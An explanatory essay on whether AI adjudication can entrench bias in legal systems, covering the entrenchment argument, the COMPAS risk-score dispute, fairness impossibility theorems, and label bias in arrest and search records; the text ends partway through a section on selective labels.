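# Can AI Adjudication Entrench Bias in Legal Systems?

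## The argument and the systems it concerns

Adjudication means deciding a legal dispute, or a person's legal position, by applying law to facts. Courts, tribunals, government agencies and private arbitrators all do this. In AI adjudication, a software system either makes the decision or supplies a score, recommendation or draft that shapes it. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, describes AI systems as rapidly becoming an important part of how judges around the world reach decisions. Supporters hope for cheaper and more consistent justice, but some legal scholars fear that these systems will make old unfairness permanent.

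Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman set out that fear in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), an article in the Stanford Technology Law Review. AI adjudication leans on whatever it can observe and count, and they argue that this emphasis on data could insulate the legal system from legitimate criticism and so let bias flourish. They make the case in a few dense sentences, which break down into four premises:

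1. Legal records carry bias. The most discussed example is crime data that reflect racial bias in law enforcement, but Re and Solow-Niederman hold that every dataset grows out of existing social structures and is open to the same problem.
2. A system that relies on such records recreates their bias or makes it worse.
3. Criticism of the system weakens.
4. Adoption is hard to reverse.

If all four hold, bias becomes entrenched. This is the entrenchment argument.

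Premise 3 is the argument's main addition to the familiar complaint about biased police data, and Re and Solow-Niederman give several reasons for it. Existing data, however biased, serve as the default basis for decisions until somebody shows what is wrong with them, which is hard. An algorithm also looks scientific, and that alone will reassure many observers. Those who remain unconvinced need technical skill to find the fault and explain it to others. Re and Solow-Niederman point to the early fights over algorithmic fairness, in which critics and companies could not agree on which measure shows that a tool does not discriminate, and courts keep buying these tools while the experts argue.

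Their last reason is that a developer can satisfy today's critics by promising to fix the bias in a later version. The court then adopts the tool, and once it is in use the developer has much less reason to keep the promise. Premise 3 overlaps with premise 4 here, because the promise does lasting damage only if the court cannot easily back out. Two terms distinguish the premises. Insulation is a reduction in people's ability or willingness to detect, voice or act on valid criticism of a legal system. Lock-in is a state in which a system is hard to change even after people know its faults.

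Premises 1 and 2 establish only that a system is biased, which can happen without AI. Entrenchment also requires something that keeps the bias in place, and insulation and lock-in can partly substitute for each other here. Hidden bias will persist even if the court could easily replace the software, and visible bias will persist if the court has signed a long contract and let go the staff who used to do the work. An opponent of the argument therefore has to refute either one of the first two premises or both of the others.

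Re and Solow-Niederman concede that human discretion is already biased and that AI adjudication could make the bias more visible and easier to correct. They reply that promises of better AI lead to the adoption of early versions, and that even if AI is more perfectible than human judgment on balance, critics would still face a new kind of obstacle. This second reply is weaker than the claim that AI adjudication entrenches bias, because a system can be harder for a layperson to criticise and still end up less biased than the judges it replaced, provided that the people who *can* criticise it get results.

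They state some claims more firmly than others. They write that a system relying on biased data *will* recreate or even worsen the bias, but that the emphasis on data *could* insulate the legal system and that the process *may* resist effective critique. The firmest claim is also the one statisticians can check most directly. The claims about public criticism, which give the argument its force, are forecasts about how people and institutions will behave.

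### Codified and equitable justice

Re and Solow-Niederman discuss bias as part of a larger argument about what people come to want from courts. They contrast two ideals. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgment, in which the judge asks what would be fair to this person in these circumstances. Codified justice favours standardisation over discretion, so that the same facts produce the same result whoever hears the case. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to strengthen the codified ideal because AI offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. They also expect a public used to codified justice to ask for more AI.

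Codified justice is much older than machine learning. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss new scholarship, notes that Re and Solow-Niederman's article cites two precedents, the US federal sentencing guidelines and the matrices that officials use to decide disability benefit claims. *The Use of Algorithms in Criminal Adjudication* (2020) argues that criminal justice has long used algorithms, if an algorithm is a set of rules that a machine could execute, and that the sentencing guidelines are a strikingly mechanical example.

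In Re and Solow-Niederman's account, AI also puts pressure on the law itself. Some definitions of murder require that the killer had a "malignant heart". A machine cannot easily measure that, and bringing in a human to judge it starts to look inefficient. They suggest it then becomes tempting to redefine the crime in terms that software can handle. They have the same worry about remorse and sincerity, which seldom appear in a dataset, and they add that AI judges might not update their views as human judges do.

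The difference between equitable and codified justice affects insulation from criticism, because a critic needs a standard to appeal to. "The court never considered whether I was sorry" is a serious complaint under equitable justice, but there may be no way to raise it under codified justice. Codification can, however, help critics who complain of bias. When a written rule gives two similar people different results, anyone with the rule and the two files can show it, whereas bias in a judge's hunch is much harder to demonstrate. It is a separate question whether that advantage survives when the rule is a proprietary program or a model with billions of internal settings.

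### How a model learns from past cases

Premise 2 depends on how a model is trained. A model is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case into an output. Its makers derive the rule from past cases instead of writing it by hand. They divide each case into features and a label. Features are the facts the model may use, such as age, employment history and prior record. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as an arrest or a past sentence. Training software adjusts the rule to make its outputs fit the labels as closely as it can. The court then supplies the features of a new case, and the model returns a prediction.

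An invented bail tool shows the arithmetic. Suppose its makers have records of defendants whom judges released, with rearrest within two years as the label, and suppose training settles on this rule:

z = −1 + 0.4 × (prior arrests) − 0.05 × (age − 20)

probability of rearrest = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 30-year-old with three prior arrests gets z = −0.3, or a probability of about 43 per cent. With five prior arrests, the same person gets z = 0.5, or about 62 per cent. If two people have behaved identically but one has the two extra arrests because police patrol that person's area more heavily, the tool rates that person as the greater risk. Training could not have prevented this, because it compares the model's output with the record, not with what people did.

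The training label also determines whose decisions the model imitates. A model trained on rearrests predicts what the police will record, while one trained on past sentences predicts what judges would have done, including their habitual errors. A newspaper might call both "AI judges", but they can go wrong in different ways.

A large language model, an AI system that can read case files and write rulings, learns from a huge quantity of text without anyone listing features for it. In the basic stage of training, it predicts the next word of each passage, and the actual next word serves as the label. Developers can then train it further on examples that experts have marked. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a case study of language models in courts, states that models trained on past judgments and legal text inherit the biases in them and sometimes amplify them. This claim applies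 premise 2 to a newer technology. It is plausible, but the mechanism is harder to trace than in the bail tool, where a reader can point to the 0.4.

### Four kinds of system, and who decides

AI adjudication covers risk scores, models that predict rulings, automated agency decisions, and language models that draft rulings or decide cases, all of which fall under a single label in the entrenchment argument. For each kind, it also matters whether the software advises a human or decides alone.

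Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, describes two ways of combining humans and machines. In the clerk model, AI works for a human judge in every case, as a kind of career law clerk. In the tiered model, AI handles low-level complaints and cases, and a human gets involved only if a litigant objects and appeals. If premise 3 is right and people complain less about machines, the tiered model is more exposed.

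A single institution can use technology to decide some questions and only to advise on others. The Jotwell review offers video refereeing in football as a parallel. The recording generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but it is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, where the referee makes the final decision.

A risk assessment tool is a statistical instrument that scores how likely a person is to be rearrested, reoffend or miss court. Judges in many US states use one to help determine the length of a sentence, and private companies own some of the more sophisticated versions (Humerick, *Reprogramming Fairness*, 2020). American judges still consult these tools for bail and for the risk of reoffending, according to *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026), a critical feature in The Nation that singles out a tool called COMPAS. The scores are advisory,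 so judges may depart from them, and how often they do is an empirical question.

**Models that predict rulings** take the facts of a dispute and forecast what a court will decide. The forecast becomes part of adjudication when it reaches the judge, but not when a lawyer uses it to choose between settling and going to trial. A judge who follows the forecast makes it come true. India's draft rules on AI in courts, discussed below, would forbid courts from using AI to predict the outcome of disputes.

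**Automated agency decisions.** Agencies decide who receives a benefit or which family an official should investigate, usually less formally than a court would. Re and Solow-Niederman discuss the Family Screening Tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a predictive model meant to improve decisions about which calls to a child welfare line need a response. The county consulted independent ethicists before it adopted the tool and published a summary of their analysis. The tool informs a screening decision, but a benefits office could go further and let software apply its table to each claim. Agencies seem the most likely to make decisions that no official has looked at, because so many already rely on codified justice. Re and Solow-Niederman warn in particular of a mechanised decision that triggers further automated steps, with no point at which a human can intervene.

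**Language models that draft or decide.** This is the newest kind, and the one about which people make the loosest claims. In a well-documented example from arbitration, the American Arbitration Association–International Centre for Dispute Resolution, AAA-ICDR (2025), announced an "AI arbitrator" in September 2025, trained on the reasoning of human arbitrators in its past construction cases. In November, AAA-ICDR (2025) opened it to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The law firm Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* describes a more limited system than the name suggests: both sides must opt in, the system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs it and remains responsible for it. The product matches premise 2 closely, since it learns from an institution's own past decisions. It matches premise 4 less well, at least while parties can choose the traditional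 procedure.

Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, promised in June to bring AI legal assistants to the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes in England and Wales, and AI tools to judges. The aim is to cut record backlogs. The announcement concerns assistants and tools, not AI judges.

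India has gone furthest in specifying which uses of AI courts should allow. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment on 3 June, would ban risk scoring in all court processes, including for bail, flight risk, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses. Courts could not reach an outcome by algorithm alone, but they could use AI for legal research, summaries, translation and transcription, with approval and human supervision. The court later extended the consultation to 15 July, and in late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft. Reports that India has already imposed these bans are therefore premature.

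Two provisions of the draft are relevant to premise 3. It sets a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, so an authority that refuses a tool must give written reasons. It also bars systems trained on "demonstrably biased" datasets, which means someone must first demonstrate the bias. Both provisions come close to the default that Re and Solow-Niederman feared, under which data are accepted until a critic discredits them. But the Supreme Court of India would also require an assessment of each system's training data and risk of bias before approval, followed by periodic audits, which puts part of the burden on whoever wants the tool.

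Reports of courts that decide without any human are much less well supported. Mystal writes that Estonia uses AI judges for its version of small claims, and that the Chinese government claims AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. Crootof wrote in 2019 only that an Estonian team was designing an AI agent for claims of up to €7,000, and Mystal cites no document showing that it became a working court. For China, Mystal relies on a trade-press report of a "holographic judge" and on figures from Beijing: 40 days on average from registration to resolution, hearings of 37 minutes, and 98 per cent of rulings accepted without appeal. An online court with fast human judges could produce the same figures. Neither country is reliable proof that AI already decides cases alone.

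A human signature also does not show that a human made the decision. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity, Court Rules* (2026) describes a ruling that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, covered a judge who had allegedly left an order entirely to AI. A Canadian court, by contrast, set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring errors, such as invented cases. The wording of an award can be identical whether a human read it closely or only signed it.

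## What bias means in a legal decision

The entrenchment argument assumes that legal records contain bias, but people who agree may mean different things by "bias". Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover results that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate. That definition fairly reflects how people use the word, but it does not help a court much. An accurate decision can still be unjust or disparate, and the remedy depends on the kind of bias.

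### One sentencing rule, four complaints

Suppose a statute adds six months to a sentence for every prior conviction. Police patrol the Northside district heavily and the Southside district lightly. Residents of both districts break the law equally often, but the typical Northside defendant comes to court with three convictions and the typical Southside defendant with one. The judge applies the statute exactly as written.

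Northside defendants then serve a year longer on average. This is a disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Anyone with the sentencing records can calculate it. The figure would be the same if Northside residents really did offend more often, so a disparity is only a reason to look for a cause.

**Different treatment of like cases** is closer to what people mean when they call a judge biased. Peluso Lopes lists neutrality, or even-handed treatment, among the four things that litigants expect of a fair procedure, and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an impartial tribunal. A judge who quietly waived the increase for Southside defendants would fail this test. Whether a judge who applies the statute to everyone passes depends on what makes two defendants alike, which the maxim "treat like cases alike" does not settle. The judge passes if defendants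 are alike when their records are. But if they are alike when they have *done* the same things, the statute itself treats like cases differently, however faithfully the judge follows it.

The third complaint is **error that falls unequally on groups**, which can only be measured against a true answer. If legislators wanted to punish repeated offending, the conviction count is a measure of it that misses more of the offending by Southside residents. If they wanted to punish repeated conviction itself, the count has no error. Error can also fall equally on every group. Peluso Lopes separates judges' social biases, which rest on stereotypes, from cognitive ones such as hindsight bias. A judge who always overestimates how foreseeable an accident was may be equally wrong about every group.

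Finally, **the law may be unjust even if it is applied evenly**. Even if the police patrolled both districts equally and the records were perfect, a critic could object that the statute punishes people again for crimes whose sentences they have already served. Comparing the districts would not support this objection, because the complaint is that everyone is treated worse than they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative, and notes that American constitutional law largely handles them under the due process clause and comparative complaints under the equal protection clause.

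Software would affect each of these faults differently. A program that applied the increase automatically would end the judge's favours for Southside. But it would copy the gaps in the conviction records, and it would enforce an unjust statute more reliably than any judge would. The claim that the program is less biased than the judge can therefore be true in one sense of "biased" and false in another.

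### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over bias in a legal tool depended on this ambiguity. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. Judges in nine states, including Wisconsin, received scores from such tools at sentencing, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the practice that year in *State v. Loomis*.

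ProPublica's "Machine Bias" opens with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Her score for risk of reoffending was 8 out of 10, which counted as high. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. His score was 3, which counted as low. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

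Two cases cannot establish a pattern, so ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court files by name and date of birth, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk" and counted the errors for 7,214 people.

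The main finding was a difference in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool labels high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) had a higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). The false negative rate, which is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the tool labels low risk, was higher for white defendants (48 per cent) than for Black defendants (28 per cent).

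Northpointe answered ProPublica with a 37-page critique. The company now trades as equivant, and its *Response to ProPublica* still "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe's defence used a different measure, positive predictive value, which is the share of people labelled higher-risk who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's own tables, this share was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. A tool has predictive parity when this share is equal across groups.

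A closely related property is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same observed rate of the outcome, whatever their group. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp checked this on ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among people rated high risk, 73 per cent of white and 75 per cent of Black defendants had a new arrest. The rates were 53 and 56 per cent for medium risk, and 29 and 35 per cent for low risk. The gap at low risk is not trivial, but it runs in the opposite direction from the alleged bias against Black defendants, since a low score slightly understated how often they would be rearrested.

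ProPublica looked at how COMPAS had labelled the people who stayed out of trouble, while Northpointe looked at how many people with a given label stayed out of trouble. Both reported roughly correct percentages.

#### Objections to both sides

Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica should not have merged medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial, and that Northpointe's own guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. If only high scores are counted, the false positive rates fall to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. Either side could cite this recalculation, because the ratio between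 the groups grows from about two to nearly three while the gap in percentage points shrinks by more than half.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, and Black defendants in the data had a higher base rate. ProPublica pointed to a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. With prior crimes, age, sex and later arrests held constant, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

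ProPublica's other reply was weaker. ProPublica calculated likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk label multiplies the odds of a new arrest, and got 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But its own table shows that 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores. Black defendants started from higher odds, so a smaller multiplier brought them to a similar rate.

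Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) later criticized the regression too, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from its outputs. Younger people score higher, but the relationship is not linear, and once the researchers had subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores no longer clearly depended on race. They fault ProPublica for assuming a linear relationship. ProPublica's published model actually sorted people into three age bands, but a band running from 25 to 45 is also crude. The researchers also found that a score based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, which weakens the case for treating a gap in false positive rates as proof that a tool has picked up on race.

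Rudin and colleagues also criticized the company. Their reconstruction of COMPAS contradicts Northpointe's description of the product, but they could not confirm the reconstruction because the formula is secret. The number of inputs is also disputed, and outsiders cannot check it. Rudin and colleagues write that COMPAS is based on 137 questionnaire items, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another critical study, says that most of those items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

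Then there was the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two full years, but had kept people with a new arrest regardless. The file therefore held 998 reoffenders too many. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had analysed the same file and missed it. Removing the extra people changes some figures a good deal and leaves others alone:

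| | Black, original data | White, original data | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake does not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not involve them. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's case, since a higher-risk label was right only about half the time and the difference between the groups in predictive value grew from four percentage points to six.

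### Why a tool cannot pass both tests

While the two camps argued about which of them had misread the data, statisticians showed that the conflict would have arisen with almost any tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from one identity:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the base rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who go on to have the outcome. The identity follows from the definitions, without any theory about crime or courts, and holds for any group sorted into high and low risk.

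Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups. If the first group has a base rate of 50 per cent, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent. If the second has a base rate of 30 per cent, the first factor drops from 1 to 0.43 and the false positive rate falls to about 17 per cent.

Of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 will reoffend, and the tool labels 300 of them high-risk. Since 60 per cent of its high-risk labels are right, it must have labelled 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40 per cent of the 500 people who will not reoffend. Of 1,000 people in the second group, 300 will reoffend, and the tool labels 180 of them high-risk. It must therefore have labelled 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17 per cent of the 700 who will not reoffend. The tool identifies the same share of reoffenders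 in both groups, and its high-risk labels are right equally often, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk if they belong to the first group.

When base rates differ and PPV is equal, the two error rates therefore cannot both be equal, unless the tool never labels anyone high risk by mistake. Chouldechova calculates that keeping PPV equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28 per cent to around 70 per cent. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend. She suggests that letting PPV differ may sometimes be better, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. A court that did so would be treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many would call bias in the ordinary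 sense.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off at all. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
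- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

To see why, let x be the average score of people who will have the outcome and y the average score of people who will not. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p·x + (1−p)·y = p, which rearranges to (1−p)·y = p·(1−x). This can hold for two different values of p only if both sides are zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so the tool is never wrong about anyone.

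How much this matters in practice depends on how large a difference is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) gives more weight to an experimental study of 18 real datasets, in which researchers who allowed small differences found many models that did reasonably well on several measures at once. The two findings are compatible because researchers choose what counts as small. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that as base rates move apart, a designer has to give up more fairness for the same predictive power. Neither of Kleinberg's exceptions was close to being met in Broward County, where COMPAS's binary labels were right for about 65 per cent of people and base rates were 12 or 13 percentage points apart.

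### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results prove only that certain percentages cannot all match. People often read them as proof that fairness itself is impossible, which Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call "mistaking the map for the territory". Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one measure over another. They also point out that their result is not specific to computers. Human judges estimating the same risks would face the same conflict.

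The theorems also rely on the recorded value of p, which in the COMPAS data is the rate of new *arrests*. Arrests are a faulty measure of crime, so a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the record and still overstate how dangerous one group is. Chouldechova raises this as a key limitation of her analysis. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which tests a method for trading one fairness measure against another, uses the COMPAS data only as a technical comparison, on the ground that no reliable record of true reoffending exists for the people in it. The algebra still holds, but it is unclear whether the percentages in the Broward County table reflect defendants' behavior or police practices.

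### Which measure a court should prefer

Philosophers and statisticians have defended most of the possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. Without calibration, the same score would be stronger evidence against a member of one group than against a member of another. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a practical argument for calibration. If a judge knows that a score of 7 means one thing for white defendants and another for Black defendants, the judge has a reason to take race into account every time.

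*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds an objection to measuring bias by error rates. Legal and economic ideas of discrimination usually concern the margin, meaning whether everyone has to meet the same standard. Error rates depend instead on how many people are well above or below that standard. Suppose a court detains anyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds 50 per cent. In one group, half the people have a risk of 60 per cent and half have a risk of 20 per cent. Of every 100 people, the court detains 50. It detains 20 of the 60 who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In another group, only a quarter have the higher risk, so the court detains 25 of every 100. It detains 10 of the 70 who would not have reoffended, a rate of 14 per cent. The rates differ even though the court applied the same standard to both groups and every risk estimate was correct.

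This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as *proof* of discrimination, but it does not show that calibration is enough to make a tool fair. A tool that ignored everything about defendants except race, and gave each one the base rate for that race (51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones), would be perfectly calibrated within groups, yet no court should use it. Others doubt that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and sees no good reason to think otherwise about algorithms. Lily Hu objects that a tool calibrated for Black and white defendants, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to, so a score never quite means the same thing for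 everyone.

The argument for judging bias by error rates is that mistakes can harm one group more than another. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy in which people labelled high risk get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the width of the sentencing range multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a range of twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. This extra time would be undeserved even if the risk scores were calibrated.

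That argument depends on what a high score leads to. Sandra Mayson and others note that false positives look quite different if a high score brings help with housing or drug treatment instead of detention. Robert Long would have courts weigh the harm that errors do to each group and set the threshold accordingly, since high bail may do more damage to someone who is already poor. But equal error rates are a strange goal in themselves, because a court could equalise false positives by detaining more low-risk white defendants without freeing any Black defendants. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone avoid this problem by calling a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonably burdening the others.

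Some critics think the debate over fairness measures is beside the point. Rudin and colleagues regard a verifiable explanation as part of a fair procedure, and they consider transparency more urgent because people can argue usefully about a formula only if they can read it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of commercial early warning systems, draws on political philosophy to argue that equal error rates do not bring equal justice where the basic structure of a society is unjust. Like the complaint that a law is unjust, this objection cannot be met by adjusting a score. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows mathematically that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair.

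Deborah Hellman's position seems the most workable for a court that decides about detention. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a *sign* of possible unfairness that needs explaining, not as proof of it. A court could treat a difference in false positive rates the same way, and require calibration as a condition of using the score at all. Under that approach, COMPAS roughly meets the calibration condition, but its makers still have to explain why Black defendants with no new arrest were labeled higher-risk so much more often than white ones. Differing base rates explain part of the gap, and differences in measured history explain only some of the rest. Chouldechova found that the odds of a false alarm were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record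 and the seriousness of the charge.

Courts have seldom chosen which notion of fairness an algorithm should adopt. According to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), the algorithm's designer often makes that choice. In Broward County, the designer was a private company, which defended its product using a fairness measure on which the product performed well.

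## When a model inherits bias from legal records

Before anyone argues over fairness measures, a tool's designer has decided what it will predict, which past cases it will learn from and which facts about a defendant it may use. Bias in legal records can enter through any of these decisions. Depending on how a model learns from the records, it can reproduce their bias or favour the group that officials treated worse. Re and Solow-Niederman's claim that a system relying on biased data will recreate the bias or make it worse, like the slogan "bias in, bias out", is therefore right only in some cases.

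### Arrests in place of offences

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime. No record shows who commits crimes, so most tools instead predict a stand-in, called a label, such as arrest or conviction. Label bias is error in the label that differs by group, as when two groups offend at the same rate but one is arrested more often. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term more broadly for any mismeasured outcome, and consider the problem present in virtually every real use of such algorithms. Label errors matter much less if they are random, meaning unrelated to the information the model has about a person, but errors that come from where police patrol are not random in this sense.

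Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence within two years. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter of those in the second, so the records contain 100 arrests in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that predicts arrests accurately will score the first group twice as high on average, although people in both groups are equally likely to offend.

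Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the problem, because the model is calibrated to them. Its maker could even truthfully tell a court that the two groups have different base rates of arrest, and that under the impossibility theorems no imperfect tool can then equalise every measure of fairness. The maker would be using the theorems to excuse a difference that the police had created.

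It is hard to say how large this effect is in practice, because there is no record of the missing offences. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate it for four scores in current use, including two from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. They applied the tools' published rules to arrest records from Harris County, Texas, then compared the scores of Black and white people of the same sex, in the same broad age band and with similar arrest records. Black people scored only 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, where 100 points is a tool's full range.

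Next, the researchers estimated how many offences the arrest records had missed. If police make 20 arrests for an offence and arrest one offender in five, there were about 100 offences. The arrest rates came from two national surveys, one about people's own drug use and drunk driving and the other about crimes they had suffered. When Zilka and colleagues matched people on this estimated record of offending, the gap between Black and white people's scores grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. They had to apply national rates to a single county and assume how the unrecorded offences were distributed among real people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a tool can look nearly even-handed when evaluators compare people with equal arrest records, but much less so when they compare people who have probably committed the same offences.

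Arrest data can also err against white defendants. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed violent crimes known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the cases with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19 per cent), and small for murder and rape. If equal shares of the white and Black populations committed robbery and police arrested them at those rates, a model trained on the arrests would rate white people as nearly twice as likely to commit robbery.

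Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may help them less. Under either explanation, a low arrest rate is a sign that the police serve a neighbourhood poorly.

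The data cover only crimes known to the police that involved one offender and one victim, and they cannot show which arrests were of the wrong person. Fogliato and colleagues accept that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police look for offenders instead of responding to a victim. The direction of label bias therefore depends on the offence and the place. A tool that predicts "any arrest" combines offences for which the bias probably runs in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the score which direction dominates.

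### Learning from what officials decided

Models that predict what an official would have done inherit bias almost automatically. If judges gave one group longer sentences for the same conduct, an accurate model will predict longer sentences for that group too, because its accuracy is measured against the sentences those judges gave. Training on many judges may average out the effect of one judge's bad mood, but it will preserve any habit they share.

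Other models predict a real event, but the records show whether it happened only if an official made a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases them, and police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying drugs only if they search. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. The effect of biased officials is much less obvious here, and *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that it can be the opposite of what the slogan "bias in, bias out" implies.

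Suppose police search 40 per cent of group A and find contraband in 10 per cent of those searches. They search 10 per cent of group B and find contraband in 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 people in each group, that means 400 searches and 40 finds in A, and 100 searches and 20 finds in B. A designer can build at least three different models from these records:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B |
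|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Only people whom police searched | 10% | 20% |
| Whether police found contraband, with everyone unsearched counted as clean | Everyone | 4% | 2% |
| Whether police search the person | Everyone | 40% | 10% |

One biased police force has produced three models, which score A at half, twice, and four times the level of B.

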